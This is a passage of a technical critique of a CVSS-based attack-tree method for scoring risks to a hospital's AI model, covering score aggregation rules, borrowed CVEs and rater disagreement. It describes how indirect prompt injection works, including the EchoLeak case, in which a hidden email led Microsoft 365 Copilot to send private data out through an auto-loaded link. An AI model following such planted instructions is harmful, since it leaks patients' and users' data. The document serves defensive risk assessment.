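Nagaraja and Bahsi accept Mansour Bahar and Wazan's finding for single attacks but argue that it doesn't apply to whole systems. They say CVSS can provide "meaningful differentiation" when threats are linked into paths, but not when attacks are scored in isolation.

Their own table contradicts this for a system without defences. The path scores of the 15 branches are less varied than the exploitability scores of Mansour Bahar and Wazan's eight prompt injections, even though those are all single attacks of one type. The path scores have an entropy of 0.70, compared with 1.41 for the prompt injections. This comparison is rough, because different raters produced the scores and a branch covers more than one technique.

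When they discuss the clustering, Nagaraja and Bahsi defend the method differently, saying that the absolute score matters less than the structure of the tree and the change in the score after a defence is added. They warn that equal scores don't mean two risks are equivalent or need the same remedy. They also concede that CVSS v3.1 can't express some behaviours of language-model services, such as endless tool loops, and that different attacks therefore get similar scores.

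The point about structure is sound, because the prompt-injection branch directs attention to users' computers and prompt filters, and the orchestration branch to integrity checks and the separation of contexts. But an engineer can see this from the tree without any scores. For a path that scores 3.89, the scores don't even show which half to strengthen first, because the precondition and the execution step are both at the maximum.

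Adding defences spreads the scores out. In the paper's four defended versions of the prompt-injection path, the base score falls from 7.5 to between 5.3 and 6.5. The authors describe the scores as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison, but these figures compare versions of one path, so they don't help a team decide which of the 13 equally scored branches to work on first. A hospital choosing among the three data-access branches would need other grounds, such as whether the model was trained on patient records.

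## Are the rules for combining scores sound?

Taking the highest score at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node is mathematically consistent, and it suits ratings like CVSS's better than adding or multiplying. The majority complexity rule is inconsistent because it can lower a path's score when the attacker gains another way in and can give different scores to two trees that describe the same attacks. A small change to the rule fixes both problems.

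### The laws a rule must obey

Mauw and Oostdijk showed that two attack trees can look different and still represent the same attacks. A sound calculation should give both trees the same value, so that the result doesn't depend on how the analyst drew the diagram.

Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, set out the conditions for this. An attribute domain is a set of values with two operations, one for OR nodes and one for AND nodes. Neither the order nor the grouping of a node's children may affect the result. For the usual calculation from the leaves to the root to be correct, the AND operation (△) must also distribute over the OR operation (∇):

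x △ (y ∇ z) = (x △ y) ∇ (x △ z)

The distributive law requires that doing x together with either y or z has the same value as choosing between "x and y" and "x and z". If the law holds, the analyst needs to visit each node of the tree only once.

Some reasonable-looking rules break this law. Budde and Stoelinga's example is the cost of defending against every attack. A defender has to block every alternative at an OR node, so the costs add up, but only the cheapest step at an AND node, so the rule takes the minimum. Suppose blocking x costs 3, and blocking y or z costs 2 each. The left side of the equation is then min(3, 2 + 2) = 3 and the right side is min(3, 2) + min(3, 2) = 4, so the rule gives two different costs for defending against the same attacks.

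For trees with ordered steps, Jhawar and colleagues add a third operation for SAND nodes. They also list a complete set of laws for rewriting one tree into an equivalent one. An analyst can check a scoring rule by replacing the nodes in each law with the rule's operations and seeing whether both sides still agree. One of these laws concerns a choice of preconditions before an execution step:

SAND(OR(p1, p2), V) = OR(SAND(p1, V), SAND(p2, V))

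*An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (Eades, 2018) gives an example of this kind of rewriting. In one tree, a thief steals a bank card, gets the PIN from either the owner or a sticky note, and then withdraws money. A second tree lists two complete thefts, one for each way of getting the PIN. The thefts are the same in both trees, so their scores should be too.

### Three pairs of operations on one tree

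Suppose an attacker can read a patient's record by two routes. Route A is a single hard step, while route B has three steps, each easier than that one. The figures are made up.

| Step | Exploitability | Days of work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: steal a clinician's password | 2.22 | 4 | 40% |
| Route B: gain write access to a page the assistant consults | 2.84 | 3 | 50% |
| Route B: hide instructions in the page | 3.89 | 2 | 70% |
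| Route B: get the model to follow them | 3.89 | 2 | 70% |

The steps of route B form an AND node, and an OR node joins the two routes.

| Measure | OR | AND | Route A | Route B | Value at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Maximum | Minimum | 2.22 | 2.84 | 2.84, by route B |
| Days of work | Minimum | Sum | 4 | 7 | 4, by route A |
| Chance of success | Maximum | Product | 40% | 24.5% | 40%, by route A |

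All three pairs of operations obey the distributive law. Budde and Stoelinga list the pairs for time, probability and the skill an attack requires. Skill takes the lowest value at an OR node and the highest at an AND node. This is the exploitability rule with the scale reversed, so that a higher value means a harder step.

The measures favour different routes because a sum or a product depends on every step, while a minimum depends only on the hardest one. Route B therefore looks better to the attacker on exploitability and worse on the other two measures.

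### Why maximum and minimum suit ratings

CVSS ratings are ordinal: they have an order but no fixed distances between them. High attack complexity is harder than Low, but by no defined amount. Taking a maximum or minimum depends only on that order. If the analyst replaced 2.22, 2.84 and 3.89 in the example with 1, 2 and 3, route B would still be rated easier.

Adding scores requires knowing the distances between them as well as their order. Suppose the analyst rates the time for each step as short, medium or long, and codes these as 1, 2 and 3. Two medium steps then add up to 4, so they count as longer than one long step. Coding long as 5 instead keeps the labels in the same order but reverses the result, because two medium steps still add up to only 4.

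Maximum and minimum also give correct results when a leaf appears more than once. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) give an example in which an attacker must do either a or b, and also either b or c. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. Doing b once meets both requirements and costs 2, but the usual calculation adds the cost of b twice and gives 4. The maximum or minimum of two equal numbers is the same number, so a repeated leaf does not distort the result. This is useful for Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees, which reuse leaves such as prompt injection.

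These advantages depend on the steps having a common scale. A score of 2.84 for both a stolen login and a prompt injection must mean that the two are about equally easy.

### Arithmetic inside CVSS

Each leaf's score is a product of weights, so the ranking depends on their exact values. In the prompt-injection path, the man-in-the-middle attack scores 2.22 and the stolen API key 2.07. The man-in-the-middle attack has High complexity, which has a weight of 0.44. If that weight were 0.40, High would still count as harder than Low, but the attack would score 2.02 and fall below the API key. The change would move no base score at this Scope by more than 0.3, which is less than the half-point error that the working group behind the formula accepted.

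Adding impact at the goal is also arithmetic on ratings, and it makes one point of exploitability worth exactly one point of impact. An attack with the maximum exploitability of 3.89 that causes a Low loss of confidentiality has an impact of 1.41 and a base score of 5.3. A much harder attack, with an exploitability of 1.62 and a High loss of confidentiality, has an impact of 3.60 and also scores 5.3. The formula therefore gives the two attacks equal priority, although whether they deserve it is a matter of judgement.

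In Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees, adding the impact score cannot change the ranking of the paths, because the impact is always 3.60. The addition would matter if a team used a fixed threshold. FIRST describes one in the payment card industry, which adopted CVSS version 2.0 in 2007 and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. If a hospital applied the same limit to the path scores, every network attack would exceed it, since even the hardest scores 4.2.

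Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have been prominent critics of CVSS, for example in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021). In *Representing Information*, CERT/CC, the university's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, recommends a process with qualitative inputs and outputs and no "(unjustified) shifts to quantitative calculations". Turning "High" into 0.44 and multiplying it by 0.85 is such a shift unless someone can justify the numbers. Taking the maximum or minimum of ratings avoids this problem because it requires no numbers.

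CVSS-SIG, the FIRST group that maintains CVSS, recognised some of these problems early. According to its history of version 2, NIST's statisticians reviewed the formulas then in use and raised concerns that included "multiplicative equations issues" and vulnerabilities that clustered at a few scores.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a different approach, which starts with experts comparing groups of vectors. FIRST intends changes in score to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. This answers part of the objection, because experts rank the groups before numbers are assigned, but the result is still a number. The guide isn't a direct reply to the Carnegie Mellon researchers.

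The new approach also makes the path method harder to update, because a ranking of groups of whole vectors doesn't supply a separate weight for each metric. Nagaraja and Bahsi expect that an analyst could move to version 4.0 by replacing the weights at each leaf and keeping the other rules, but that would require those separate weights.

### Long chains and many alternatives

If a path's score is the minimum of its steps' scores, a path with one step at 3.89 and a path with five steps at 3.89 both score 3.89. This conflicts with Nagaraja and Bahsi's statement that exploitability "accumulates along the attack sequence". If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the one-step path would succeed 50% of the time and the five-step path about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

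Taking the maximum has the opposite fault, because five footholds at 3.89 score the same as one. If each worked half the time, again independently, an attacker who could try all five would get in 97% of the time. Together, the two rules make long paths look easier than they are and goals with many alternatives look harder than they are.

Multiplying the probabilities isn't always right either. If one missing software update makes all five steps possible, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of completing the chain is still 50% and the minimum is correct. However the steps are related, the chance of completing the chain is at most the chance of its hardest step, so the minimum is an upper limit.

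The minimum has a practical advantage when the values are rough ratings. One analyst may draw "gain access to the page and hide the text" as one step, while another draws it as two. If both halves get the same score as the whole, the minimum gives the same path score either way. With a product, splitting a 50% step into two 50% steps would halve the calculated chance of success, even though the attack is the same.

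Exploitability scores cannot simply replace the percentages in these examples. Multiplying five scores of 3.89 would give 891, which means nothing. Accounting for the length of a chain requires different inputs, such as measured probabilities.

### Order hardly matters

Under the minimum, a SAND node has the same value as an AND node with the same children. Jhawar and colleagues show what a separate operation can add by calculating the time needed to take over the file server in their example. The three steps of the ordered route take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, or 15 in total. The two memory errors on the other route take 8 and 9 units, but the attacker can exploit them at the same time, so that route takes 9. If the attacker had to exploit them one after the other, that route would take 17 units and the ordered route would be faster.

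The order of P and V doesn't affect the minimum of their exploitability scores, because min(E(P), E(V)) stays the same if they are swapped. Order matters in Nagaraja and Bahsi's procedure only because it sets V's complexity from the preconditions and never sets theirs from V.

### Testing the majority complexity rule

Nagaraja and Bahsi explain why they adopted the majority rule but don't test it against the laws for equivalent trees. The tests and the repair below are not from their paper, but apply its formulas and vectors to cases it doesn't calculate.

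In one example, a path has one precondition, the hijacked computer, followed by a prompt injection that works across a network without privileges or help from a user. A second version of the path adds the man-in-the-middle attack as an alternative way in.

| Preconditions | E(P) | Complexity of V | E(V*) | Path score | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked computer (3.89, Low) | 3.89 | Low | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
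| The same, or man-in-the-middle attack (2.22, High) | 3.89 | High, by the tie rule | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |

The attacker can still do everything they could before and now has another option, yet the base score falls by 1.6 points, from High to Medium. A hospital's score could improve if it removed encryption from its web sessions, exposing them to interception.

The rewriting law for choices before an execution step fails as well. With the hijacked computer as p1 and the interception as p2, the two equivalent trees have these scores:

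```
SAND(OR(p1, p2), V)
  = min(3.89, 2.22)
  = 2.22                     base score 5.9

OR(SAND(p1, V), SAND(p2, V))
  = max(min(3.89, 3.89), min(2.22, 2.22))
  = 3.89                     base score 7.5
```

In the second tree, each precondition has its own copy of V. Each copy has only one precondition, so the majority rule gives it that precondition's complexity. The injection is therefore easy after hijacking the computer and hard after intercepting a message. In the first tree, it is hard in both cases.

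An attribute domain gives each leaf one value and combines those values. The majority rule doesn't fit this pattern, because the value of V depends on which other leaves are in the tree. Maximum and minimum without the majority rule would pass the test.

Counting preconditions also makes the score depend on how finely the analyst divides them. The published prompt-injection path has four preconditions with Low complexity and one with High, the man-in-the-middle attack. An analyst could split that attack into four preconditions: interception on public Wi-Fi, on the hospital network, at the internet provider, or through a forged certificate. If each kept High complexity, Low and High would tie at four each, and the base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9 even though the system and the possible attacks had not changed.

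Counting ties as Low instead of High wouldn't solve the problem. The path in the first test would stay at 7.5 after the interception was added, but adding a second difficult alternative would create a High majority and lower the score.

The procedure applies two rules to the same path that assume different kinds of attacker. Letting the majority decide is plausible for an attacker who arrives by a typical route, but Nagaraja and Bahsi's OR rule assumes one who always picks the easiest route. Someone who has hijacked a computer keeps that access even if interception is difficult.

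The conflict appears in one of the paper's own examples, where two preconditions have Low complexity and a defence raises one of them to High. The tie rule then makes the execution step harder too, which lowers its score from 2.84 to 1.62. The paper's reason is that a foothold that is harder to achieve leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. But the defence doesn't change the other precondition, so an attacker who uses that one is in the same position as before.

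### A repair

The remedy is to work out V separately for each precondition, take the minimum for each combination, and then take the maximum of the results:

E(path) = the highest value, over all preconditions pᵢ, of min(E(pᵢ), E(V with the complexity of pᵢ))

This keeps Nagaraja and Bahsi's idea that a fragile foothold makes the next step harder, but applies it only to an attacker who uses that foothold. There is no vote, so there can be no ties. Each precondition contributes a number that doesn't depend on the others, so adding an alternative can only raise the path score or leave it unchanged. Splitting a precondition into parts with the same vector doesn't change the score, and the two equivalent trees in the test both score 7.5.

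For the published prompt-injection path, the calculation is:

| Precondition | E(pᵢ) | Complexity | E(V) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account or session | 2.84 | Low | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Hijacked user computer | 3.89 | Low | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Low | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | 2.07 | Low | 3.89 | 2.07 |
| Man-in-the-middle attack | 2.22 | High | 2.22 | 2.22 |

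The highest value in the last column is 3.89, so the base score remains 7.5. The other 12 branches that score 7.5 also keep their score, and prompt flooding stays at 6.5. A path can reach 3.89 only if its easiest precondition has Low complexity, and the execution step also scores 3.89 with Low complexity.

The flaw in the majority rule therefore did not distort these published scores, but it can affect shorter lists of preconditions and paths with defences. In the small tree for reading another patient's record, the repair gives min(2.84, 3.89) = 2.84 for logging in as an ordinary user and 2.22 for intercepting a message. The path score is the higher of the two, 2.84, which raises the base score from 5.9 under the majority rule to 6.5.

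One remaining weakness is that the procedure ignores the complexity in V's own CVE record, so an attack that is difficult in itself gets scored as easy after an easy foothold. Suppose the injection works only when the model processes two documents in a particular order. The attacker can't control that order, so V should have High complexity, however easy it was to hijack the computer. An analyst could fix this by giving V High complexity whenever either the foothold or V's own record has it. This would still satisfy the rewriting law, because V's own record is the same in both trees, but it could lower some of the published scores, depending on the complexity in the borrowed records.

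### FIRST's rule for chains

FIRST's guidance on chained vulnerabilities addresses another problem, that an earlier step may satisfy the requirements of a later one. FIRST therefore scores its example chain from flaw B to flaw A at 8.8, one point higher than Nagaraja and Bahsi's procedure gives.

FIRST's score is more reasonable for this example, but taking the least restrictive value of each metric can make other chains look too easy to exploit. Suppose the first flaw has the vector AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N and scores 2.22, and the second is flaw A, which has the vector AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N and scores 1.83. The combined vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which scores 3.89. The chain would look easier to exploit than either flaw alone, even though the attacker must still overcome the first flaw's High attack complexity.

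Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid this result by taking a minimum. But if V's borrowed vector requires a login that the foothold already provides, that login counts in both halves of the path, which is the double counting they set out to prevent.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by removing from the later step any requirement that the earlier step has already met, then taking the minimum. In FIRST's example, B gives the attacker both local access and an account. Without those requirements, A scores 3.89, and the path score is min(2.84, 3.89) = 2.84. Adding A's impact of 5.87 gives 8.71, which rounds up to FIRST's score of 8.8. In the second chain, if the first flaw also gives the attacker access and an account, the path score is min(2.22, 3.89) = 2.22, which still reflects the difficulty of the first flaw.

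This method requires the analyst to record what each foothold gives the attacker. A CVSS vector lists only what an attacker needs beforehand and what damage follows, so the analyst would have to add that information to every precondition in the tree.

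## How reliable are the scores given to single steps?

A step's score depends heavily on which published flaw the analyst bases it on and how they interpret a few CVSS definitions. In the prompt-injection path, the preconditions get their maximum score of 3.89 from three flaws in servers, although the step is about malware on a user's computer. Professional raters also disagree about the same flaw's exploitability score, sometimes by more than a point.

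### The nine borrowed vulnerabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi score the path with nine CVEs, seven for the preconditions and two for the injection. By their criteria, each CVE must involve the same technique as the step and put the attacker in a comparable position. Few of the nine clearly meet both criteria.

| Step | CVE | What the flaw is | Match with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account or session | CVE-2025-22222 | A basic user of VMware Aria Operations, a tool for managing data centres, can retrieve a plugin's credentials | Poor: the attacker already has an account and doesn't take over another user's |
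| Hijacked user computer | CVE-2025-22457 | Memory error in Ivanti's remote-access gateways | None: a gateway |
| | CVE-2025-53770 | Flaw in Microsoft SharePoint Server | None: a server |
| | CVE-2025-32433 | Flaw in the remote-login server of Erlang/OTP, a programming platform | None: a server |
| Malicious authorised user | CVE-2025-42957 | A logged-in user can inject program code into SAP's business software | Partial: an insider, but one who exploits a software flaw |
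| Stolen API key | CVE-2024-12012 | A Zettler network gateway puts password hashes and session tokens in web addresses | Partial: a leaked secret, but not an API key |
| Man-in-the-middle attack | CVE-2024-50691 | Sungrow's Android app ignores certificate errors | Good on technique, but a phone app rather than a web session |
| Direct injection | CVE-2024-5184 | Prompt injection in EmailGPT, an email-writing assistant | Good |
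| Indirect injection | CVE-2025-46059 | An email with hidden instructions makes a program built with LangChain run code | Good on technique, but the supplier disputes the flaw |

The hijacked computer matters most because it alone raises E(P) to 3.89. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, collects CVE records and adds ratings. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-22457 Detail* (2025), an attacker without an account can run code remotely on three Ivanti gateway products. A hospital might well use such a gateway, and an attacker could perhaps reach the assistant through it. But the tree describes malware on a clinician's own computer, which usually requires the clinician to open something first.

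The SAP flaw used to score the malicious user is also a loose match. Exploiting it requires an account with access to one vulnerable module and a particular authorisation, according to H-ISAC (2025), the health sector's information-sharing organisation. A hostile clinician needs only access to the chat box to try to mislead the assistant.

Nozomi Networks' *Use of GET Request Method With Sensitive Query Strings* (2025) describes an attacker who reads the secrets from a victim's browser or from network traffic, then logs in with the password hash. This resembles the theft of the key, but the rating depends on how that gateway leaks its secrets.

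NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) marks the indirect-injection flaw as disputed. The flaw concerns the Gmail component of LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models. The supplier blames the code execution on user-written code that ignored LangChain's security practices. The dispute concerns what happens after an email carries hostile instructions to a model, not whether an email can do so. A healthcare assistant may have no comparable unsafe code. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the CVE without mentioning the dispute.

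### Scoring the steps directly

An analyst can also rate a step directly from FIRST's definitions instead of using a CVE's ratings. The direct ratings below are not from the paper, and each assumes one specific version of the attack.

| Precondition | Borrowed E | Assumed attack | Direct vector | Direct E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | 2.84 | A user enters a password on a fake login page | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 2.84 |
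| Hijacked computer | 3.89 | A user opens a malicious attachment | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 1.83 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | A clinician types the instructions | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | 2.07 | A developer left the key in public code | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 3.89 |
| Man-in-the-middle attack | 2.22 | The attacker gets into the network path | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N | 2.22 |

Three of the five scores stay the same. The score for the hijacked account is unchanged by coincidence. The VMware flaw requires an account and the fake login page requires a user action instead, but CVSS gives both requirements a weight of 0.62.

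The other two scores change the result. If the hijacked computer scores 1.83 and the API key has its published score of 2.07, E(P) falls to 2.84 and the path's base score falls from 7.5 to 6.5. The branch for user session compromise in the data-access tree reuses this injection path, so its score would fall too. If a malicious website hijacks the computer through a flaw in the clinician's browser, that step would score 2.84 instead of 1.83, but the path score would be the same.

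If the API key is in public code, however, E(P) goes back up to 3.89 and the base score to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi's description of the step includes "exposed or misconfigured API keys", so this reading is at least as natural as the one they scored. The published result may therefore be right, but for a different reason. This reading would direct the team to a different control, since protecting clinicians' computers doesn't prevent the use of a leaked key.

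Using the worst case among several suitable CVEs tends to push scores up. The NVD published 40,009 CVEs in 2024, according to *From Description to Score*. In that paper's own collection of vulnerabilities, about 73% had the attack vector Network, and most had Low complexity. An analyst who searches long enough will probably find a flaw with the maximum score of 3.89 for almost any step on a network, so that score is weak evidence about the step.

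### Two vectors for one flaw

Even a well-matched CVE may not have a single official score. The supplier, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA can each publish a vector for it. CERT.dk's *fkie_cve-2025-22222* (2025), a copy of the NVD record, contains one vector from VMware and another from NIST. For the disputed LangChain flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) has a vector from CISA, and Red Hat, a software company, gives its own preliminary rating in *CVE-2025-46059*. NIST has not scored the flaw.

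| CVE | Rater | Attack complexity | Scope | E | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22222 | NIST | Low | Unchanged | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| | VMware | Low | Changed | 3.11 | 7.7 |
| CVE-2025-22457 | NIST | Low | Unchanged | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| | Ivanti | High | Changed | 2.22 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-46059 | CISA | Low | Unchanged | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| | Red Hat | Low | Changed | 3.89 | 8.3 |

The Ivanti flaw has the largest difference between the supplier's and NIST's exploitability scores, 1.67 points, because Ivanti rates the attack complexity as High and NIST rates it as Low. The base scores are closer because Ivanti's choice of Scope partly offsets its lower exploitability score. Nagaraja and Bahsi give no rule for choosing between two vectors for the same CVE. Their values for this flaw match NIST's, but the choice doesn't affect their result because the SharePoint and Erlang flaws also represent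 the hijacked computer.

Scope causes smaller differences. SAP's rating in MITRE's *Code Injection vulnerability in SAP S/4HANA (Private Cloud or On-Premise)* (2025) sets Scope to Changed, which gives the flaw an exploitability of 3.11. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep Scope at Unchanged and get 2.84.

Using only the exploitability metrics avoids some disagreements. CISA and Red Hat differ on Scope and all three impact metrics for the LangChain flaw, but agree on all four exploitability metrics. For the Android app, Sungrow (2024) rates the integrity impact Low, while the vector in CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-50691* (2025) lists it as High. The base scores are 6.5 and 7.4, but the exploitability score is 2.22 in both.

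### Where prompt injection leaves room for judgement

CVSS defines its metrics for conventional software flaws. When the attack is a planted page that an AI assistant reads, scorers can defend more than one value for each metric.

**User interaction** is None in a direct injection, because the attacker types the text and no one else has to act. In an indirect injection, a clinician's ordinary question may lead the assistant to the planted page. FIRST counts any action by another person that the attack needs, which favours Required. One could still argue for None, because the clinician makes no mistake and would have asked the question anyway. If the assistant reads incoming messages automatically, nobody needs to ask anything, and None is clearly right.

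**Attack complexity** is harder to score because a language model may follow the same instructions one time and ignore them the next. Two attackers could use identical text and still warrant different scores. If an attacker can send the prompt a hundred times, they can expect some attempts to work, so Low is reasonable. An attacker who plants the text in a page and has to wait for one particular clinician depends on conditions outside their control, which points to High.

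CVSS scores privileges by the rights the attacker must have beforehand, even though the assistant may act with a clinician's extensive rights. An attacker needs no account to send an email, but needs at least a basic one to edit the hospital's internal knowledge base, and usually a login to type into the assistant. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree, that last login is part of the precondition, so they can reasonably leave it out of the execution step.

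Scorers could disagree even on attack vector, which seems the easiest choice. Network seems right for an assistant that runs on a server. But if the clinician downloads a document containing the hostile text and opens it in an assistant on their own computer, the attack resembles FIRST's standard example of a Local attack.

The table shows what these choices do to the score, with the paper's impact of 3.60 added in the last column.

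| Reading of the injection | Vector | E | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, no user action, repeatable | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| A user's question counts as interaction | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| The attacker needs a basic account | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| An unreliable prompt counts as High complexity | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| A downloaded document, opened on the user's computer | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | 1.83 | 5.5 |
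| Unreliable prompt and user's question | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Unreliable prompt, user's question and basic account | AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:R | 1.18 | 4.8 |

The base score for an injection can range from 4.8 to 7.5 depending on how a rater interprets it, which is more than the full spread of scores across the paper's 15 branches. Some of the rows describe different attacks, but a rater who knows only that a step is called "indirect injection" can't tell which row applies.

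Scorers also have to judge whether Scope is Changed when an injected instruction makes the assistant alter an entry in the record platform. For an attacker with a basic account, rating Scope as Changed raises the exploitability score from 2.84 to 3.11. The right value depends on whether the hospital manages the platform separately from the assistant, which a team may not know at the design stage.

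Some of these disagreements don't affect the path score. If one analyst gives indirect injection 2.84 and another gives it 3.89, direct injection still scores 3.89, and the OR node above them takes that value in both cases. The majority complexity rule also replaces any judgement about the injection's own complexity.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a real example of data access through indirect injection. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an attacker could steal information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. The attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot a related question, the assistant retrieves the email along with private material. The instructions lead it to put that material into a web address that the victim's software loads automatically,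 without a click, which sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, with low attack complexity and no privileges or user interaction required. Its exploitability score is therefore 3.89, the same as Nagaraja and Bahsi's score for indirect injection, which supports their choice of vector. However, Microsoft treats the victim's question as part of normal use. If the question counted as user interaction, the exploitability score would be 2.84 and the base score 8.2.

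The paper's fixed settings would give EchoLeak a base score of 7.5, while Microsoft gave it 9.3. Microsoft set Scope to Changed, which alone would raise the score to 8.6, and added a Low loss of integrity, which accounts for the rest. Both scores are based on the same rating of how easy the attack is.

A path for EchoLeak would also need more than a single leaf for injection. The email had to reach the victim's mailbox, get past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, and be relevant enough for Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot's answer then had to get around restrictions on outside links. Microsoft's vector covers the completed chain, so an analyst who copies it onto the injection leaf and then adds separate leaves for retrieval or data transfer would be scoring those steps twice.

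### How closely raters agree

Raters often disagree about ordinary software too. According to *From Description to Score*, Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. The attack vector and privileges required metrics were especially prone to error. Because individual participants were inconsistent, having one person do all the scoring would not make the ratings stable.

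NIST also compares its own ratings with those of suppliers and other databases. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 12/17/2024* (2024) covers 40 CVEs that the vulnerability database VulDB had rated. Each CVE is rated on eight Base metrics, and NVD and VulDB agreed on 244 of the 320 values (76.3%), so they disagreed on an average of almost two metrics per CVE.

The comments explain some of the differences. For CVE-2024-1832, VulDB rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as Low, while NIST rated them as High, in part because the description listed no limiting factors. For CVE-2024-1821, VulDB chose the attack vector Adjacent, while the NVD analyst chose Network because information was missing. With the other exploitability metrics at their easiest values, this change would raise the exploitability score from 2.84 to 3.89. Missing information can therefore make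 a flaw look easier to exploit, and much information is missing from early designs.

Language models have the same difficulty. *From Description to Score* gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs, leaving out the CVE numbers to keep the models from recalling the published vectors. Each prompt contained two worked examples. The table compares the most accurate model on each metric with a baseline that always picks the most common value.

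| Metric | Baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 89.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% (GPT-5) |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% (GPT-5) |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% (GPT-5) |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% (GPT-5) |

The models often confused None with Low when rating the privileges an attack requires, which can change an exploitability score from 3.89 to 2.84. If GPT-5's errors on the four exploitability metrics were independent, it would get all four right for about 47% of the CVEs. The real share could be higher, because its errors may cluster on the same CVEs. Accuracy here means agreement with the published vector, which is one rater's opinion.

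The models misjudged many of the same CVEs, and combining their answers helped only slightly. The researchers attribute many of the errors to descriptions that were ambiguous or lacked context. Such descriptions limit how accurate a better model or a panel of raters could be. The description of a leaf in an attack tree is often even shorter. For example, "stolen API key" omits where the key was and how the attacker got it.

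An OR node makes overrating worse because it takes the highest score. Suppose a path has five preconditions that should all score 2.84, and each has an independent 10% chance that a rater mistakenly gives it 3.89. The chance that at least one gets the higher score, which raises E(P), is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Underrating one of the five doesn't lower E(P), because the others still determine the maximum. Errors at the leaves therefore don't cancel out, and a longer list of preconditions is more likely to contain a score that is too high.

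### What CVSS version 4.0 changes

FIRST's newer version resolves some of these questions by splitting metrics that covered too much.

| Problem | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A user does something ordinary | User interaction is None or Required | Passive interaction, as opposed to Active, where the user takes a deliberate step such as importing a file |
| The attacker must get past a built-in defence | Part of attack complexity | Attack complexity |
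| The attack needs particular conditions in the target system, or a position in the network path | Part of attack complexity | A separate metric, Attack Requirements |
| The harm reaches another system | Scope is Changed | Separate losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems |

A clinician's question would fit Passive interaction fairly well. A prompt filter would affect attack complexity, and the need to intercept traffic would count as an attack requirement. Memorised patient data, which Nagaraja and Bahsi have to assume, could arguably count as one too. An analyst could rate harm to the assistant and to the record platform separately, but someone would still have to decide where the boundary between them lies. The new metrics are less helpful for unreliable prompts, because neither attack complexity nor attack requirements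 measures how often a model follows the same prompt.

CVSS 4.0 has no exploitability formula for Nagaraja and Bahsi to reweight. It sorts vectors into 270 groups, looks up the group's score, and adjusts that score for the vector's position within the group. Exploitability and impact both help determine the group, so an analyst can't get an exploitability score on its own and add the impact later at the goal.

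The closest substitute is a pair of levels that version 4.0 uses to form the groups. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction together give one of three levels:

- The highest level is for network attacks that need no privileges and no user interaction.
- The middle level is for attacks with at least one of these three advantages, but not all of them, and no need for physical access.
- The lowest level is for attacks that need physical access or have none of the three advantages.

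Attack complexity and attack requirements together give one of two further levels, depending on whether both are at their easiest values. An analyst could use the resulting six combinations in a tree, but they are far coarser than version 3.1's 34 exploitability scores. For example, a network attack that only needs a user to ask an ordinary question would share the middle level with one that needs administrator rights and a deliberate action by a user, although their version 3.1 scores are 2.84 and 0.90.

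The levels alone also don't give a complete order for the six combinations. For example, they don't determine whether an attack at the highest level of the first scale with difficult conditions is easier than one at the middle level with easy conditions. Taking a maximum or minimum requires that comparison, so moving the method to version 4.0 would require a new ranking of exploitability as well as new vectors for the leaves.

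## Can the scores show which defence works best?

The scores can rank defences, but the ranking depends on how the analyst drew the tree. On Nagaraja and Bahsi's prompt-injection path, controls around users' accounts and computers lower the base score more than controls on the prompts do. If indirect injection has its own branch, the order reverses, and the controls around users leave the score at 7.5.

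### How a control changes a score

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a control by changing one or more exploitability metrics at the step it protects:

- Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. It raises privileges required from Low to High.
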